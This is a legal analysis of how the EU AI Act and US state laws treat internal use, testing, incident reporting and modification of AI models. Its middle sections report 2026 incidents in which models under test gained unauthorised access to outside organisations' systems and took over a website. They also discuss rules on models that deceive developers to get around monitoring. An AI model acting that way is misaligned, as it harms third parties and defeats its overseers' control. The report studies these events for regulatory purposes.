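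| An outside laboratory gets access only to test the model | probably not placed on the market | not deployed | before deployment |
| Business customers in France start paying for access | placed on the market | deployed | deployed |

### Duties that begin before release

Some duties start before any of these events. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements, before placing the system on the market. The duty to notify the Commission about a model that will pass 10²⁵ training operations can also arise during training.

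The EU's code of practice for the most capable models goes further, but it applies only to companies that sign it. Pistillo quotes its commitment to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Such work mostly happens inside laboratories, so assessing a model only at release would be too late.

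According to Pistillo, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models, and to cover this in their published safety frameworks. The state receives regular summaries of these assessments, but the public transparency report is due only on deployment. Officials may therefore learn about the risks of an unreleased model long before the public can read anything about it.

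Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that transparency laws should rely less on deployment. They expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. They also warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less carefully. Regular reports on unreleased models would avoid some of this problem and relieve the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch.

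### Internal use under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't say whether it covers models and systems that a developer uses only internally. Pistillo examines four ways of bringing them within Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope:

- the developer puts a system into service by using it itself in the EU
- the developer's internal supply counts as placing a system on the market
- the developer is a deployer established or located in the EU
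- someone uses the system's output in the EU, even though the developer is elsewhere

The argument from the developer's own use has the clearest support in the Act's text, because the definition of "putting into service" expressly includes own use. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, dates putting into service from the end user's first use in the EU. If a laboratory's engineers in Paris start using an in-house coding assistant in their daily work, the laboratory has probably put it into service. If all the engineers are in San Francisco, it has not, and the Act would apply only if the laboratory supplied the assistant in the EU or someone there used its output.

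But these arguments are all about systems, and a coding assistant isn't a high-risk system, so the laboratory would have few duties for it. The heavier duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, like the one inside the assistant. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The laboratory's duties for the model could therefore also start on the day the Paris engineers first use the assistant. But this argument rests on a recital, not on the Act's articles.

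The same recital contains an exception for purely internal processes. Schnurr explains that it applies if the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others, if they don't affect people's rights, and if the model doesn't have systemic risk. A recruitment agency that had substantially modified a model would meet these conditions if it used the model only to sort invoices, but not if it used it to rank applicants. Schnurr adds that a back-office model may gradually come to support a service for customers, even if nobody outside the company ever receives the model. The company could then lose the exception without noticing. The leading laboratories can't use the exception for their most capable models, because those models have systemic risk.

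Pistillo concludes that the Act does not cover testing before internal deployment, but does cover internal deployment itself unless a company developed and uses the model or system solely for scientific research. Pistillo still calls the question open. This reading is coherent, but applying it requires a date on which a laboratory stopped testing a model and began to rely on it. That date may be hard to identify when the same engineers test the model and rely on it in the same week.

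### The research exemption

Article 2(6), one of the Act's two exemptions for research, covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption lasts as long as that remains the purpose. A university's protein model that only its biologists use would qualify. A commercial chatbot would not qualify merely because biologists use it, since its developer didn't build it specifically for science.

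Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. According to recital 25, this includes "product-oriented" work, so the exemption covers a company preparing a chatbot for sale as well as a university. The finished product must still comply once the company releases it.

Researchers can lose the research exemption without meaning to. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that computer scientists may become liable under the Act by publishing their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, as they routinely do alongside their papers. The Act reduces this risk by excluding free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A university could also argue that publishing its results isn't a commercial activity.

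The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. The exemption applies if the recruitment agency tests its CV-ranking chatbot on 300 invented CVs, but not if it tests the chatbot on 300 real applicants for real jobs, even if the agency calls this a pilot.

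Article 60 offers a regulated way to run such a pilot, but only for high-risk systems. The agency would need a testing plan, registration, supervision by the national authority and the applicants' informed consent. It could run the test for six months and extend it for another six. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the agency to delete their data, and the authority can inspect without warning (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60*). If the agency meets all the conditions, the pilot doesn't count as placing the chatbot on the market or putting it into service.

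Schnurr finds no equivalent of Article 60 for general-purpose AI models or for systems that aren't high-risk. A regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme set up by an authority, can include real-world tests, but the Act's definition of a sandbox mentions only systems. The lack of an equivalent rarely matters for systems that aren't high-risk, because they would have few duties anyway. It matters more for models, because a developer that tries a new model on real users is either still doing exempt research or has taken on all the duties of a provider.

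A provider can also lose access to Article 60 testing by misclassifying its system. For example, it may decide that its hiring tool isn't high-risk because the tool only prepares material for a human assessment, and then test it outside Article 60. If the national authority later reclassifies the tool as high-risk, the applicants in those tests will have gone without the protections that a high-risk pilot requires.

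### Comparison sites, A/B tests and private previews

Developers regularly show unfinished models to outsiders, and Schnurr uses three such practices to examine where exempt research ends. On public comparison sites such as LMArena, people compare replies from different models and give feedback, and many new models appear there before commercial release. In an A/B test, a company sends some users of an existing product to an updated model and compares the results. In a private preview, a company gives selected business customers early access.

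A comparison site is the easiest of these to defend as research. California's exception fits it well, because the developer provides the model mainly for evaluation. The AI Act's definition of supply has no such exception, and it makes no difference that the site is free. A visitor in Madrid might ask about her tax return and act on the answer. The developer's best argument that this isn't supply comes from the Blue Guide, which counts a supply only if the product is meant for end use in the EU. The developer could argue that it put the model on the site to collect votes, not to advise taxpayers.

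This reply is less convincing for an A/B test. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and its developer moves 2% of them to a new model for a month. Two million people then use the new model for their usual tasks, some perhaps without knowing it. In the EU, the developer has supplied the model to them through a commercial service, and they are its end users. In California, the developer could still argue that its primary purpose was evaluation, because the exception doesn't limit the number of people or the length of the test. Read that way, the exception would let a developer release a model to millions of people before its transparency report was due.

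Schnurr notes that a regulator could treat an A/B test of a high-risk system either as research on the new version or as the use of a modified product, which might then need a new conformity assessment.

Whether a model in "private preview" counts as deployed depends on how customers use it. A bank that answers real letters with a preview model is using the model in its business, and neither the EU nor California requires a release to the general public for deployment. If the contract allows the bank only to try the model on old letters and report what went wrong, the bank is evaluating it. The terms of use and the bank's conduct are therefore better evidence of deployment than the label or the number of customers.

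Schnurr wants guidance from the Commission on all three practices. Treating every outside test as a release would burden companies that update their products constantly, while a generous exemption for tests would let them delay their duties by calling each release a test. It would be sensible to draw the line at whether people rely on the model's output for something other than the test. Most comparison sites would then count as research and most A/B tests as releases, though some cases would remain difficult, such as the visitor with the tax return.

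### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The targets included Hugging Face for OpenAI's models and three organisations each for Anthropic's and Google's.

The Commission says the AI Act already covers such events. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would judge each incident separately.

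Pistillo warns against confusing these two arguments. The argument about a model's whole life assumes that the Act covers the model, then extends the provider's duties back to its training. The argument about internal use is that the Act covers a model even if nobody outside the company has it. Suppose a laboratory starts training a model in January, an incident happens in June and the laboratory releases the model in October. On the first argument, the laboratory already had duties in June. If it scrapped the model in July instead, that argument would be much weaker, because the Act defines a model's provider as someone who places it on the market, and nobody did. The internal-use argument would still work, since it doesn't depend on a later release.

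*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers take the opposite view, that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. They have a good case, because Article 2(8) exempts "any" testing before release, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On this reading, a model under test isn't yet a general-purpose AI model, so the duties for such models don't yet apply.

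The Commission can answer that the Act requires developers to notify it about some models before training ends, which would make little sense if none of the Act applied before release. It could also rely on the exemption's exclusion of real-world testing, since the models did act outside the laboratory. But the definition of real-world testing describes a planned test of a system "for its intended purpose", and nobody planned to test these models on uninvolved companies. Even if the exclusion applied and removed the exemption, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had placed the model on the market.

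MLex quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, as saying the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. It also quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. He thinks judging each case separately is "not enough for legal certainty", and he wants the Act updated if the exemption does cover such incidents.

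The answer may differ between two models in the same incident. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The exemption would therefore give OpenAI little help with any model it was already supplying in Europe, and the dispute would mainly concern the unreleased one. The Commission's position is strongest for models that were on the market at the time, weaker for those released later, and weakest for any that a developer abandoned.

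### Which incidents must a developer report?

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI did not file a formal report about an incident in May, when its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software. The public learned of the May incident in September from independent security researchers.

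OpenAI may have broken the reporting rule. Soares says the Act required the missing report, while Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make clear how grave an incident must be. The definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had sought internet access only for harmless tasks and public information.

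A four-day suspension is not irreversible. Cleanup costs might count as harm to property, but the harm would also have to be serious. The definition also fits models in testing poorly, because it refers to the malfunctioning of an "AI system", while the duty to report falls on the provider of a model. An event can reveal a lot about a model's ability to escape control and still cause too little damage to meet the definition.

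Accounts conflict over the reporting of another incident, in which OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission has "indeed received an incident report". Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

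Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the reporting requirement may not cover similar events in future.

The American state laws don't limit incident reports to deployed models, so it matters less that one of OpenAI's models was unreleased, but they set a high threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories, and that three of these require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

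Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets every part of that test. The models got around restrictions, but the public reports don't show whether they tried to hide it. The case for reporting is helped by the evaluation's purpose, which was to measure hacking ability rather than provoke deception. The hardest part is showing that the event raised the risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. A regulator would need details to decide whether an incident qualifies, but a company must supply them only if the incident does qualify. California's law was also the only one of the three in force in July.

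### Could the Commission restrict a model that nobody can buy?

A developer can have a duty under the AI Act even if the Commission lacks some of the powers to enforce it. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. In its definitions for systems, the Act describes withdrawal as preventing a product in the supply chain from becoming available, and recall as getting it back from deployers or disabling it. These measures seem not to cover a model that exists only on its developer's computers, because it has no supply chain or deployers.

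In the laboratory example, the Commission might therefore prove that the developer neglected its duties in June but have nothing to recall until the model's release in October. It could perhaps delay the release by using its power to restrict availability, but the Act doesn't clearly provide for that. After the release, it could restrict the model whether or not the Act had applied during the tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, finds no consensus on how the powers apply before release. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation.

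Experts also disagree about whether the AI Office can restrict models. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that the office can't restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. The text of Article 93 supports Benifei, but under that article the Commission makes a request. If a provider refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it, so Scannell is largely right about enforcement.

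Other measures would suit a model in testing better than a recall. The Commission could ask for information, evaluate the model or request safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests to Soares that regulators could limit a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. He also points out that a developer can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. Recalling one model would not fix a badly secured test environment, which the developer would use again for the next model.

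The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, after the incidents of May and July. To impose a fine, the Commission may have to show that a failure continued past 2 August, or persuade a court that it can punish earlier conduct.

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of July, as Reuters reported in Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its first formal step was to send more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information about safety, security and training, according to MLex. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Constantin, summarising that report, writes that both companies had handed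 over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's questions to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal proceedings could open within the month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the incidents affected any EU-based organisations.

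Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The penalty would then be a fine, which would avoid the problem of recalling an unreleased model. But the Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied while the models were in testing.

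## When does a change create a new model or system?

AI products often change after release. The vendor of a CV-ranking chatbot might retrain it in spring, replace its language model in summer and add video analysis in autumn. If every change created a new product in law, the vendor would have to repeat its assessments each time, but if none did, the original assessment would soon be out of date.

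The AI Act treats changes to systems and changes to models separately. A change to a high-risk system matters if the provider hadn't planned it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. When another company modifies a general-purpose model, the Commission mainly compares the computing used for the change with the computing used for the original.

### The parts of Article 3(23)

Under the Act, a high-risk system becomes legally new when it undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), the change must come after the system has gone on the market or into service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

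Adding a new login page to a hiring tool would not normally affect its compliance or change its purpose. Retraining the tool on data that makes it less accurate for older applicants could affect its compliance, and using it to choose staff for redundancy would change its purpose.

The meaning of "affect" is less clear. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, takes it to mean, broadly, a failure to comply. Schnurr includes changes after which a system meets the requirements "to a different degree". Recital 128 supports this wider reading, because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The wider reading is also more practical, since a provider can't tell whether a changed system still complies without repeating some of the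 assessment.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider may be able to reuse parts of the old one. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide, which doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect. A vendor that adds video analysis to a hiring tool would have to test the new feature and its effect on the rankings, but might be able to reuse its earlier tests of how the tool reads CVs.

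Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may never have had a conformity assessment, and its vendor would then have no list of planned changes to rely on. The system could lose its exemption through an update that the vendor of a newer competing system had planned for.

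### Planned changes and systems that keep learning

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. A hiring tool could therefore adjust to recruiters' feedback, but only within limits that its vendor had assessed.

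Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers using deep learning generally can't guarantee how a model will change before they see the new data it will learn from. They know of no technique that sets a reliable limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

A vendor can still commit to a procedure without predicting which versions will be bad. It could plan to retrain its tool every month on the same type of data, test each version on a fixed set of applications, and release only versions that are at least 90% accurate and treat different groups about equally well.

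American medical-device law has a formal process for this. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve its plan in advance.

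Changes in agents are harder to plan for. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that find new ways to use their tools, take on tasks outside their documented use, or build up memories that gradually alter how they work. A provider could set limits on what an agent may store and which tools it may combine, but a statement that the agent "adapts to its user" would be too vague to count as a predetermined change.

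### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 determines who is responsible for a modified system. If the original provider makes the change, it remains the provider. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a company can also become the provider by putting its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, even if it changes nothing else.

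A company can also become a provider by using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its human resources staff run a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if someone checks the results by hand. Schnurr, by contrast, doubts that summarising or comparing CVs is enough. These uses are hard to distinguish from screening, because an applicant can lose an interview if a summary omits a qualification.

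The original provider may not know that any of this has happened. Schnurr finds that the modifier has no direct duty to tell it, and a vendor with thousands of API customers can't easily monitor each one's use. The vendor could therefore have a duty to help a new provider it has never heard of, unless the vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, and Schnurr notes that this duty has no matching exception.

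### Changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr illustrates these rules with a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Later the retailer uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews and attendance records, and connects a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. The vendor's assessment covered none of these changes to the system's purpose, data and functions, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

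The answer is less obvious when only one thing changes. The table lists Schnurr's four variants and the fact most likely to determine the answer for each.

| Change | Who makes it | What probably decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking outside candidates for every job, not only entry-level ones | retailer | how broadly the vendor described the assessed purpose |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | retailer | whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on its effects |
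| Adjusting the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | retailer | whether the vendor assessed the range of settings it offers |
| Replacing the underlying language model with a newer version | vendor | whether the initial assessment covered a replacement with these effects |

Extending the tool to every job keeps it within the same listed high-risk use, recruitment, and Schnurr considers such cases ambiguous. But Article 3(23) refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", which here was ranking people for entry-level shop jobs. A profile that works for shelf-stackers may work badly for accountants. Under the Article's wording, the retailer has changed the purpose unless the vendor's documents describe it more broadly.

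Lowering the cut-off can widen the gap between younger and older applicants, even though it looks like the most harmless change because the retailer alters no code or training data and uses an interface that the vendor supplied. Suppose that 60% of younger applicants and 45% of older ones reach the original cut-off, and that 80% and 50% reach the lower one. The gap doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points. If the vendor had tested only the original setting, it could hardly claim to have foreseen the wider gap.

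The vendor can prevent many of these disputes by assessing a wide range of jobs, settings and updates at the start. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, because it determines who pays for later assessments. A narrow assessment is cheaper for the vendor but leaves more of its customers at risk of becoming providers. Customers would benefit from asking for the list of planned changes before they buy.

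Many small updates can also add up to a large change. If each monthly retraining shifts the rankings slightly, each update may fall short of a substantial modification, even though after three years the tool is very different from the one the vendor assessed. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on the combined effect, while acknowledging the extra cost. The check would take little work if the vendor kept the original version and ran both on the same applications.

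### A hospital update that affects other systems

Schnurr's second example is a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm sooner for those in A's high-risk class.
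- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A's change control plan covers the update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores on a different scale from the one their vendors tested, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

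Suppose C uses its sensitive alarm setting for anyone with a risk score of at least 10%. The old version of A gave an elderly patient a score of 12%, and the new version gives her 8%. The new score may be the better estimate, but C's vendor chose the 10% threshold to suit the old scores. C now waits longer before alerting a nurse. It may also give D a lower estimate of the danger, which could lead the hospital to move her out of intensive care earlier.

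Article 3(23) is hard to apply to this sequence because A changed as planned, and B, C and D did not change at all. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would sometimes treat several connected systems as one, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem. If nobody assessed the four systems together, there is no joint assessment to compare the new arrangement with.

The hospital is best placed to prevent the harm, because it knows which systems exchange data. It could run the old and new versions of A side by side for a week and compare the alarms that C would raise. It would need notice of the update to do this, but Schnurr finds that the Act largely lacks rules on how companies in such a chain should notify one another. Until the Commission addresses this, the hospital would have to put a notice period in its contract with A's vendor.

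### Missing guidelines and tests in other laws

The Commission's list of planned guidance, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. Article 96, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, sets no deadline for them, though it sets one of August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws. The May 2026 draft on high-risk systems doesn't cover substantial modification, because it deals only with classification, as *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out.

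Meanwhile, providers can look at how other laws handle the same problem.

| Rules | Which changes count | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | those that affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose | exempt if the initial assessment covered them |
| EU Blue Guide | those that alter performance, purpose or type and also create a new hazard or raise the risk | exempt if the initial risk assessment foresaw them |
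| EU Cyber Resilience Act | those that affect compliance with its essential requirements or alter the assessed purpose | draft guidance asks whether the original risk assessment anticipated the new risks |
| US medical-device rules | those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | exempt if they follow an authorised plan |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | deliberate changes that create a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination | learning is exempt if an initial impact assessment covered it |
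| California's SB 53 | those that leave a frontier model "substantially modified", a phrase the law doesn't define | no express exemption |

The Blue Guide treats a changed product as new only if the change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, a condition the AI Act lacks. An unplanned update that only made a hiring tool fairer would therefore not count under the Blue Guide, but might under the AI Act because it "affects" compliance with the rules on accuracy and bias. The Commission could avoid penalising such improvements by adopting the Blue Guide's condition. The vendor would still need evidence that the tool had improved for every group, not just on average.

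The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines "substantial modification" in nearly the same way as the AI Act. Schnurr recommends following the method in its draft guidance, which assesses software updates case by case, based on whether each one opens a new route for attackers or makes a known attack more likely or more harmful. Equivalent guidance for hiring tools might assess whether an update uses a new type of personal data or changes the error rate for any group.

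The EU's guidance on medical devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. It was written for older devices that rely on transitional rules, so it would be most useful for deciding when an older AI system loses its exemption.

Colorado's definition is narrower than the AI Act's because it concerns only discrimination. A change that made a hiring tool equally less accurate for everyone would not meet it. Legislators have amended the Colorado Act since 2024, so the definition is included here as an example of drafting, not a statement of current duties.

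A substantial modification can also shift liability for harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should decide what counts as a substantial modification of an AI product. The new manufacturer isn't liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to consumers' property, so an applicant rejected because of a modified hiring tool would need to rely on other law.

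### The one-third rule for models

Article 3(23) doesn't work for general-purpose models, which, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, have no "intended purpose" to alter. The Act's recitals accept that someone can fine-tune a model into a new one, but they don't state when this happens. The European Commission (2025) addressed the question in its guidelines for providers of these models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute:

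C(modification) > C(original) / 3

For ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the ratio of new compute to original compute is roughly the number of new tokens divided by the number of original tokens. This follows from the formula C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of tokens and N, the number of weights, stays the same. This is why the Commission chose a relative threshold, which treats large and small models alike. If the recruitment agency fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 10 million tokens. For a model first trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than a millionth of the original compute.

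The Commission accepts that few modifications today reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, but expects the number to grow. Reinforcement learning could contribute to that growth. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the first stage may have accounted for 40% of the compute used for OpenAI's o1. If another company had taken over the model after the first stage and done that training, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI had used on the first stage, which is twice the threshold.

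A company whose modification passes the threshold for creating a new model has to document only that modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company must then notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for models with systemic risk.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore increase its model's training compute by half without creating a new model, while another company doing the same work would become a provider. The original developer must still keep its documents up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, which reduces the difference between the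 two cases.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't reasonably be expected to know and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the original figure with a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier's limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

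### A modification of 22%

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company then fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵. The fine-tuning uses 22% as much compute as the original training, and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Test | Figure that counts | Threshold | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | 2 × 10²⁵ added | 3 × 10²⁵ | the second company is not a model provider |
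| EU, original compute unknown and impossible to estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ added | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | the second company is a model provider |
| California, "frontier model" | 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total | 10²⁶ | frontier model, if both companies' training counts |
| California, "frontier developer" | 2 × 10²⁵ used by the second company | 10²⁶ | neither company is a frontier developer |

In the EU, the result depends on what the second company knows about the original model's training compute. The fallback is always stricter for a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the second company has a strong reason to find an estimate. That estimate may be wrong. Anthropic's chief science officer has written that public estimates of its models' training compute are typically too high. If the true figure here were 4.5 × 10²⁵, the threshold would be a third of that, 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the second company would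 have exceeded it without realising.

SB 53's cumulative total includes computing power that "the developer" uses to modify an earlier model, but the statute doesn't make clear whether someone else's original training run counts too. If it does, the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The second company used a fifth of that amount, and the first company stopped short of it. On the most natural reading, the finished model may be a frontier model with no frontier developer, in which case nobody has to publish a transparency report about it.

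If the first company had done the fine-tuning itself, it would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and become a frontier developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a developer could stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one. SB 53's cumulative count closes that loophole when one company does both the training and the fine-tuning, but apparently not when a second, independent company does the fine-tuning. New York's and Illinois's laws share most of California's wording, so they probably have the same gap.

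The EU has a similar problem at a tenth of the scale. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would have made the second company a provider here. The final version of the section on modifiers omits that rule. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but its *General FAQ* makes that harder by stating that companies become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third.

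Several companies could also modify a model in turn. If three companies each added 30% of the original compute, none would cross the EU's threshold, even though together they would have nearly doubled the training compute. A rule based on the total compute added since the original model would apply to the third company, which would then need records from the other two.

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers set their own test for substantial modification in their safety frameworks. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold is not required to have a framework, so it may have no written test.

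### Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed

Compute is only a rough guide to how far a modification changes a model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an incident report on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of test cases before fine-tuning and in 10.8% afterwards. That difference would matter to patients regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

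Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing the original and modified models and comparing the results. One method scores each model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. They prefer this sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company can't hide a large change by dividing it into small ones. But the sum doesn't distinguish a big gain in one ability from slight gains in all of them. If the original scores 4, 5, 3 and 4, a version that scores 4, 5, 3 and 6 differs by 2 points, and so does a version that gains half a point in every area. A regulator worried about weapons would want to know which had happened.

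The other method checks whether the two models give the same answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If each question has four options and both models answer 80% correctly, two unrelated models would agree about 65% of the time. That is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for shared wrong ones. If the original and modified models agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. This method detects narrower changes than the ability scores, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

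The methods can give conflicting results. A modified model might get as many questions right as before but different ones, which would lower κ and leave its ability scores unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability scores for general-purpose models because the law defines these models by their range of tasks. They acknowledge that the scores don't capture changes in what a model tends to do. A model could keep all its medical knowledge and still recommend urgent care less often, so ability scores alone are a poor test of safety.

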